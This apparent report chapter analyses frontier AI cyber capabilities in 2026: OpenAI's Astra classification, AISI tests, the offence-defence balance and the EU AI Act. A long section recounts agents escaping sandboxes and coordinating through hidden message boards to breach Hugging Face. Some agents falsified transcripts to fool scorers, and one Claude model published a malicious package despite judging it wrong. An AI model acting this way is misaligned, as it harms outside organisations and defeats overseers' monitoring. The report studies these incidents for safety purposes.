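- It can devise a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* distinguishes High capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from Critical capability, which could open new ones.

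OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

OpenAI's cyber capability thresholds depend on society's defences as well as the model's abilities. A model that can break into many well-protected systems this year might manage only a few next year if those systems improve, and it could then fall below the threshold without changing. The definition of Critical also assumes that the model has suitable tools, so it combines raw intellectual power with some of what Bengio calls scope of action.

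### How OpenAI came to class Astra as Critical

OpenAI's models improved quickly on "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach High, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High.

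Six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and started monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

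According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring uses automated detectors that pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, mainly because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

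OpenAI classed Astra as Critical on 1 September. The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) includes a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop attacks from known flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and during it discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested Astra on a browser and an operating system that were both well protected. It found new flaws in each and combined them into working attacks.

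OpenAI paused a good deal of work on Astra in August, but some training and testing continued under the stricter controls. By September it had judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI's framework allows this, since it requires a halt to development only until the company has specified an adequate standard. But OpenAI both wrote the standard and decided whether Astra met it, which gives outsiders little assurance.

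At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with approved defenders to follow. Everyone else would get a version trained to refuse such requests. In tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% would be a serious weakness if refusal were the only safeguard, because an attacker can keep rephrasing a request. OpenAI therefore also uses automated filters, stricter limits for suspicious accounts and monitors that can stop a task. It warned that these would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defenders' work.

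### An independent test on a better-defended network

By December, AISI had its own evidence on the second condition for Critical capability. It had built a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both versions of Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the totals as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

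The models received a goal but no instructions for reaching it. They formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Its chief executive said the institute had expected the simulation to remain unsolved for much longer, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

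Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-run company's network in several ways. Its computers had automated protection, but there was no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. One important Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login details. AISI tested the models without their cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with Astra.

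The results are strong evidence that Astra can get through a fairly secure network on its own. They provide much less evidence about whether it could do so while competent people were trying to stop it. That is now the most important thing to test, because many organisations rely on their staff to notice an intruder in time.

### Limited release as time for defenders

If a model is good at finding flaws, defenders who get it before attackers do can fix those flaws first. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a cybersecurity testing alliance with companies and rival AI labs. Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* recounts that Anthropic had suggested the model was too dangerous for public release.

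OpenAI opened its cyber models to more people through tiered access. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* contrasts this programme, Daybreak, with Anthropic's tight restrictions on Mythos. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues that defenders have only a short time to prepare before attackers use AI at scale. OpenAI later committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical help, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*.

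If only a few large companies can use a model, an attacker is less likely to get it, but a small water utility or a volunteer who maintains widely used software gets no direct help. A wider access programme reaches more of these defenders, but it also creates more accounts that someone could steal or misuse.

Either way, the advantage lasts only until a similarly capable model becomes available without restrictions, probably an open-weight model that anyone can download. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

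The lower figure comes from short, specialised tasks, on which the open model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from long simulated attacks, on which GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5. The higher figure may be more relevant to defenders, because a serious attack requires many steps. However, AISI has few such simulations and so considers this figure weaker evidence.

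Other estimates are similar. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks to estimate the gap at 6 to 7 months. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) give a range of 3 to 12 months across different kinds of capability.

### A timing example

Suppose a company gives defenders a new model today, and an equally capable open-weight model will appear in four to seven months, or about 17 to 30 weeks. To fix a flaw before then, someone has to find it, the software's maintainers have to write and test a patch, and every affected organisation has to install it. The last week in which defenders can find the flaw and still finish in time is

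latest week = weeks until the open model − weeks to write the patch − weeks to install it.

The table assumes that writing and testing a patch takes six weeks. This and the installation times are invented.

| System | Weeks to install | Latest week if the gap is 4 months | Latest week if it is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser that updates itself | 2 | Week 9 | Week 22 |
| Company server with quarterly updates | 13 | Already too late | Week 11 |
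| Hospital scanner that the manufacturer must retest | 30 | Already too late | Already too late |

The browser's maintainers have a reasonable amount of time. The company server is safe only if the gap is long and someone finds the flaw early. But if the company installed patches within a week, defenders could find the flaw as late as week 10, even with a four-month gap, and the server would still be safe. Faster installation can help as much as a longer restriction on the model, and the company can arrange it without anyone else's permission.

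A gap of four to seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April would end between early August and early November 2026. Counted from Astra's classification on 1 September, it would end between January and April 2027. Help Net Security reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, which fits the second range.

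But AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3, released in July by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not match them. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly less capable than the newest frontier models. It was still the best open-weight model on cyber tasks at the time. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that its safeguards did not block offensive work.

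Open-weight models are also cheap. AISI calculated that one long simulated attack would cost, at advertised prices, about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about seventy times for the price of one run with Opus.

### Systems that cannot be patched in a few months

Many important systems, like the hospital scanner, are hard to update. A power station or water plant may run continuously, so its operators can install updates only during planned shutdowns. Medical devices often need new safety checks after a change. Some cheap internet-connected cameras and routers have no practical way to receive updates, and some old software has no one left to maintain it.

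The usual defence for such systems is to limit who can reach them. The NCSC advises organisations to patch flaws within hours where they can, and to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they can't scan, patch or monitor. Until they do, it advises them to assume that someone may already have broken in. This is good advice, but it can be hard to follow. A hospital can't disconnect its only scanner if doctors need to send the images elsewhere, and replacing it could take years.

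Publishing a patch also makes unpatched systems less safe. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, and capable models make this faster. Releasing many patches for AI-discovered flaws therefore protects organisations that update promptly but may increase the danger to those that can't.

### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack something compared with how easy it is to defend it. Scholars of war first used the idea to explain why some weapons and fortifications make attacks more tempting. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) applied it to AI and other technologies in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, arguing that when both sides invest more, the balance can move first towards attack and then towards defence.

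A simple model with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same probability p of finding any one of them. Defenders patch a share f of the flaws they find before attackers can use them. If the two sides search independently, the expected number of flaws that attackers can use is

100 × p × (1 − f × p).

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Usable flaws if defenders patch everything they find | Usable flaws if they patch half |
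|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |

In the middle column, better models help attackers at first, because they find flaws that defenders have missed. Later they help defenders, because almost no flaws remain for attackers to find. In the last column, better models only help attackers. The long-run balance therefore depends heavily on whether organisations install patches, and better tools for finding flaws don't make them do so.

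The model may be too pessimistic because it assumes that the two sides search independently. If attackers and defenders use similar AI systems, they will tend to find the same flaws, so defenders who search first could fix most of them before attackers find them. Shared blind spots, which are a weakness when one AI system oversees another, would help defenders here because attackers would tend to miss the same flaws.

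It is too optimistic because it leaves out new flaws. Companies add code every day, much of it now written by AI, so defenders have to keep searching for flaws. They could lose ground again if they stop funding that search.

### Societal adaptation

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) places defence in a wider framework. Most proposals for managing AI risk try to affect which systems companies develop and how far those systems spread. Bernardi and colleagues argue that this approach becomes harder as more developers can build a given capability, and that it also blocks beneficial uses. They recommend also putting more effort into adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion.

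"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation into three types, according to when it acts. Avoidance makes a harmful use less likely, defence stops the use from causing harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. For a hospital facing AI-assisted attacks, avoidance might include prosecuting criminal groups that target hospitals, defence would include patching and monitoring its computers, and remedy would include restoring patients' records from backups. Good backups could help the hospital recover even from an attack that exploited a previously unknown flaw.

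The main advantage of adaptation over limited release is that it works even against models that no regulator can reach. Limited release becomes useless once an equivalent open-weight model exists. But adaptation may come too late if new capabilities arrive without warning, so it works best alongside limited release.

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues also made societal resilience a fourth pillar of the Singapore Consensus research agenda, alongside risk assessment, safer development and control, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Their priorities for cybersecurity include tools that favour defenders, faster patching of critical infrastructure and shared reporting of serious incidents.

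### Have defenders kept pace?

Defenders have become better at finding flaws. The Singapore Consensus reports that new models suddenly increased the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that by June the company was using its models to find and patch critical flaws in browsers, network infrastructure and operating systems. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, another model it rated Critical, only to vetted customers. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla had begun to fix.

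OpenAI also used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of these flaws, 588 were previously unknown. The company sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, which should save them time. But people still have to check that each patch works and doesn't break anything else, and thousands of organisations then have to install the patches.

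The evidence on this later work is less encouraging. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a wave of critical disclosures known as "Black October". He cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that cyber incident responders were under strain, but interprets this as a sign that the system was working, because more people were trying to repair the internet's software. He also expects the rise in known flaws to take a long time to level off.

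Lambert's interpretation is plausible, but the same facts would also fit a system close to its limit. A high number of disclosures could mean that defenders are finding flaws before attackers, or that software is less secure than anyone thought. It would be more useful to know what share of flaws attackers exploit before a typical organisation installs the patch, and whether that share is rising.

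The NCSC's assessment in December suggests that many organisations have not caught up. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own, given the security practices the agency commonly sees. He also advised treating any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He did not think the Zero Energy results showed that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

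So far, defenders with good access to AI and enough staff seem to be using the extra time well. There is much less reason to think this is true of schools, hospitals and small firms, which make up a large part of society's defences.

### Why biology is different

A program that attacks a computer can be copied instantly, tested within seconds and used from another country. Someone who wants to cause harm with a pathogen, however, has to obtain materials, work in a laboratory and notice when an experiment has gone wrong. An AI system's advice may help with planning, but people still have to do the physical work.

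The physical steps also give defenders chances to intervene, such as by screening DNA orders, a practice the Singapore Consensus recommends extending. But the comparison is less favourable to defenders once a pathogen starts to spread, because developing a vaccine and distributing it to billions of people takes far longer than updating a browser.

OpenAI's framework rates a model's biological capability as High if the model can help novices create known biological or chemical threats meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 could. The rating rises to Critical if the model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment. Such a connection would remove much of the physical barrier to creating a threat, so access to automated laboratories could widen a model's scope of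 action as much as internet access does.

The best test so far of whether AI advice helps with the physical work is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They asked 153 novices to carry out a series of laboratory tasks using either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% (about five) in the internet-only group.

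The result is reassuring about the mid-2025 models in the trial. It shows that a model can do well on written biology tests and still fail to turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. But so few people completed the sequence that the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

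The results for individual tasks also suggest some benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a modest disadvantage as well as a large benefit.

Models have since surpassed experts with doctorates on some tests of dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, according to the Singapore Consensus, but no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. A new trial would need many more participants, or tasks that more beginners can finish, to show whether the models' better answers now lead to better laboratory work.

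## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents reached outside systems

AISI's simulations contain nothing real for a model to damage. In 2026, however, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computers of organisations that had not agreed to take part. In each case, the agents' scope of action was much wider than their developer had planned. The incidents differ in how the agents got this extra scope, which affects what a developer would have to change to prevent another.

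### What OpenAI meant its agents to reach

The largest incident began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. The agent has to retrieve a hidden flag, as in a capture-the-flag exercise. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with no direct internet connection. The agents could download software packages from an internal server called Artifactory, which was almost their only link outside the sandbox. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests to measure the most its models could do.

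In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI identifies two models: GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers already used, and an unnamed research model of about the same size. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and never intended to release it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the research model powered about 95% of the agents in the attack.

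The agents were supposed to work in isolation from each other, but they all used the same Artifactory server, where each could see traces of what the others had downloaded.

### Two months of warnings

The first sign of trouble came on 8 May, when OpenAI accidentally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive files it could not open. The agent tried and failed to make the Artifactory server fetch the files, but left a file of its own there. Four days later, an agent that needed a protein database left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, eventually using the server as a message board.

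By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information on the board. An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time. A month later, agents gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

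The agents' traffic crashed the server on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaw that had given agents control, removed their shared login from new work and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The people in charge of incident response still did not realise how important the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

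OpenAI's staff had observed the agents' behaviour more than once but did not understand what it meant, so they did not intervene in time. A rule to stop the test after any unexplained internet access would probably have helped more than additional logging.

### From the message board to Hugging Face

OpenAI had replaced the server with a fresh copy, which erased the old messages. On 8 July, agents found another way to communicate by putting messages in the names of folders they created. The agent that started the main board had an impossible task and was asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

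Agents also regained internet access through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. They then took over a program belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company. The customer had left the program open to anyone online, Modal's chief technology officer told Reuters in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Modal's platform remained secure, but the customer's program gave the agents a base outside OpenAI.

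On 10 July, an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face that users had accidentally exposed, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers reveal its own files, including more credentials. That afternoon, another agent ran commands on a Hugging Face machine. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling a single process to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

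About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board took part in the attack. Some became coordinators and assigned others to different parts of Hugging Face's network. The agents ran commands on 41 production workers, the programs that process users' datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. They altered a private repository, but the change never reached a released product.

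*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to contain cyber test challenges and solutions. The agents could have done much more damage, so the harm was limited partly by what they happened to be looking for.

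### How the attack ended

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR thinks some external process ended them, but could not find out which. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and got Modal to close their outside base. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the attackers had rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path. Locking them out was impressive, but Hugging Face did it after the main coordinators had stopped.

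Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

Agents were still attacking OpenAI's internal research systems. On 19 July, they gained administrator control of a group of machines there, and unusual activity connected with Artifactory set off an alert. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July the two companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI stopped the tests that day, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

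### Why the agents did it

Hugging Face inferred from its logs that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their tests. METR could also read the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, and found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool a scorer they expected to read their transcripts. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But a published paper about ExploitGym led them to expect that the scorer would reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way.

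OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have earned perfect scores by submitting the flags they had calculated, so breaking in did not help them even to cheat.

Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the board. An agent that gave up easily would have caused less trouble, but it would also be less useful to customers with difficult problems.

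Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things", which fits the limited damage. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, so they had not mistaken it for part of the test. They joined in because they expected the research to help the group.

Training may have encouraged this behavior. OpenAI's review found that models had been rewarded for getting around the limits of earlier tasks. For example, one agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original, and the training process rewarded the result. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

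METR's investigation did not cover training, so OpenAI is the only source for this explanation. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to determine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes address the cause.

OpenAI also ran a test that helps to separate propensity from capability. It measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym, first with the sparse instructions used for research and then with the instructions and software that customers get. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold in the customer setup, even though the model and its underlying capability were the same. The experiments are preliminary and OpenAI ran them itself, but they suggest that a model able to carry out this attack may rarely attempt it in other conditions.

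### Agents that falsified their own records

Some agents tampered with the evidence that overseers rely on because they were trying to fool the automated scorer. They developed a technique that made a transcript show one command while the agent ran another. METR found false entries of this kind in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of those it examined. All were small, obvious tests, and METR found no agent that had used the technique to hide a larger scheme. Whenever the agents reasoned about tampering, they aimed to fool the scorer rather than people.

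OpenAI writes that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless the two describe different runs or logs. The discrepancy is worth resolving for a developer that relies on transcripts to reconstruct what its agents did.

Three METR investigators spent six days at OpenAI examining around 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They did not have time to read everything themselves, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR reports that these analysis agents made errors and tended to adopt the perspective of the agents they were reviewing. It could not rule out that the analysis agents had lied. The investigation therefore faced the problem of overseers that share blind spots with the systems they oversee.

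### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cyber tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into the systems of a real organisation. The six runs affected three organisations in total.

All six runs used environments from Irregular, a firm that builds cyber tests. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out of anything. They mostly used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords.

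In the first incident, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack shared its name with a real website. Over four runs, the model obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the real company's data. In every run, it eventually recognised that the system was real but continued.

In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions that told a fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. To open a PyPI account, the model needed an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. It tried to find a free number, then tried several ways to get money for one, but all of these attempts failed. Eventually it found an email provider that did not require one.

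Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package. One belonged to a security company that automatically scans new packages for malware, and Mythos 5 used the company's stolen credentials to get further into its network. Early on, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged.

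In the third incident, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets after it failed to reach the intended one. It broke into one company's web application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that its newest model behaved best, but acknowledges that three uncontrolled incidents cannot establish a trend.

A fourth case took longer to find. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accessed outside systems in January and that Anthropic did not discover this until August. Cases at Meta and Google also involved Irregular. When several developers use the same testing firm, a mistake by that firm could affect all of them.

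Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate doesn't measure how often Claude attacks real systems when it can, because in many of the other runs Claude may have had no working route to the internet or no reason to look for one.

| System | Intended access | Actual access | What it affected | Who noticed | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | A package server | The internet, through unknown flaws in that server | Hugging Face, a Modal customer and OpenAI's research systems | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Many agents stopped for unknown reasons; Hugging Face locked out the rest |
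| Claude Opus 4.7 | A simulated network | The internet, by mistake | One company's credentials and database | Anthropic, in its July review | No outside intervention |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulated network | The internet, by mistake | 15 systems, including a security company's scanner | PyPI removed the package; Anthropic found the attack in July | PyPI's removal ended the downloads |
| Anthropic's research model | A simulated network | The internet, by mistake | One company's web application | Anthropic, in its July review | The model stopped itself |

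### How well outside defences worked

PyPI's automatic systems removed the malicious package after about an hour, without help from Anthropic. That probably prevented many more infections, but fifteen systems had already run the code, and the removal did nothing about the credentials that Mythos 5 had stolen. The security company's scanner, itself part of society's defences, gave the model a way in because it treated PyPI packages as safe to install.

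The organisations affected in Anthropic's three incidents did not notice the intrusions, but Hugging Face detected the one into its systems because it uses language models to sort through security alerts. It then closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, estimates that the company rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure. Most companies would struggle to detect such an attack, let alone recover from it this quickly.

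Safeguards on commercial models hindered Hugging Face's response. Leading models refused its staff's requests to analyse the attack logs because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead used the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recommends that defenders prepare such a model in advance. Limiting access to cyber capabilities can therefore hinder defenders, which is a reason to give vetted defenders access before an emergency.

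The law is another outside defence, though a slow one. Hugging Face reported the attack to the authorities before it knew that OpenAI was responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the US computer crime statute, and compares the case to the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped onto the early internet in 1988. A prosecutor might find intent hard to prove, because OpenAI did not ask its agents to attack anyone.

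### Two studies by the AI Security Institute

Real incidents show what can happen, but not how often, because nobody planned them as experiments. Two AISI studies provide rates.

In the first, AISI gave agents live internet access in 122 test runs and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, or about 8% of runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 14%. If the rate stayed at 8%, a company that ran 10,000 similar tasks should expect an unsanctioned action in about 800 of them. Because the agents already had internet access, the study gives evidence about their propensity to take unsanctioned actions but does not show whether they could have obtained that access themselves. An agent that stayed within bounds may have been unable to exceed them, or may not have been inclined to.

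The second study used a simulation. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, completed an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had asked it to. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. If the two models had the same tools and permissions, access can't explain the difference. It could come from propensity, capability or both, since the rate of completed attacks is

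completed attacks = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed.

The same results would appear in either of these invented cases:

| Explanation | Model | Runs with an attempt | Attempts that succeed | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra tries more often | Astra | 32.4% | 90% | 29.2% |
| | Sol | 7.0% | 90% | 6.3% |
| Astra succeeds more often | Astra | 32.4% | 90% | 29.2% |
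| | Sol | 32.4% | 19.4% | 6.3% |

In the first case, better training could reduce Astra's rate to Sol's without making Astra less capable. In the second, Astra is no more inclined to attack than Sol, but its greater ability makes the same inclination more dangerous. Counting failed attempts as well as completed attacks would help distinguish the two cases. Neither case gives a rate for the public version of Astra, which has filters.

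### Poor security or capable agents?

Many security professionals would blame these incidents on familiar mistakes. On this view, the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, but it used known techniques. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the lessons were already known. Companies should isolate anything that executes code, give machine accounts as little access as possible, replace credentials often and watch for unusual behaviour.

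This explanation fits Anthropic's incidents well. If someone had checked the internet connection before the tests, none of the three could have happened as it did. In July, Anthropic judged them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. But a misconfigured network does not explain why Opus 4.7 continued after it recognised that a target was real.

OpenAI made mistakes too. It gave many agents the same login, set them impossible tasks and let a test continue after its staff had linked the test to suspicious activity. If the on-call staff had stopped the test in June and not restarted it until someone understood the message board, the July attack would probably not have happened. Hugging Face and the Modal customer also left weaknesses that a careful security review might have found.

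However, OpenAI took some of the steps that ordinary practice requires, and they were not enough. It found the flaw that had given agents control of Artifactory, reported it to the software's developer, blocked the vulnerable routes and started again with a clean server. Within about two days, agents were back on the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw. Companies cannot patch flaws that nobody has found, so they need several independent barriers to ensure that a single unknown flaw does not give agents a way out. This is also an old principle, but few companies would have applied it rigorously to a server that supplies software packages.

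The strongest reason to think capability mattered is that the same mistakes would have been almost harmless with weaker models. The flawed package server mattered little until a system could use it to connect to the internet. A 2023 chatbot in the same sandbox, with the same login and the same server, would probably have got no further than a few error messages.

The number of agents made small errors more dangerous as well. OpenAI launched tens of thousands in parallel. Suppose 20,000 agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is

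1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ 86%.

If the agents couldn't communicate, about two on average would escape, but with a message board those two can tell hundreds of others how to do it. Testing one agent at a time would therefore badly underestimate what the group could reach. This problem may not be unique to OpenAI's models, since METR notes reports of other companies' agents improvising message boards.

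The July attack is some of the best evidence so far for Bengio's concern that a capable system could widen its own scope. The agents began with a narrow connection and acquired credentials, an outside base and control of other people's machines. The attack is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue for strong external limits, because several of the limits in place were poor. But it suggests that their approach will take more work as models improve, because a shared login or an open test program that was a tolerable risk with last year's agents may be a serious one with this year's.

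## The EU AI Act: generality, high-impact capabilities and a compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains legal tests for both of Bengio's properties but gives much more weight to capability. Companies automatically have the strictest duties if their model is capable enough, as estimated mainly from its training compute. A model's autonomy, tools and number of users lead to those duties only if the European Commission, the EU's executive body, decides to single out that model.

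### How the definitions fit together

The Act has separate rules for AI models and for the systems that people build from them. The rules for models apply to the "provider", the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the definitions.

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The model's provider must document it, give information about it to the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

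High-impact capabilities are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A systemic risk is specific to such capabilities and significantly affects the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the models.

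Providers of models with systemic risk must also test those models (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from theft and intrusion.

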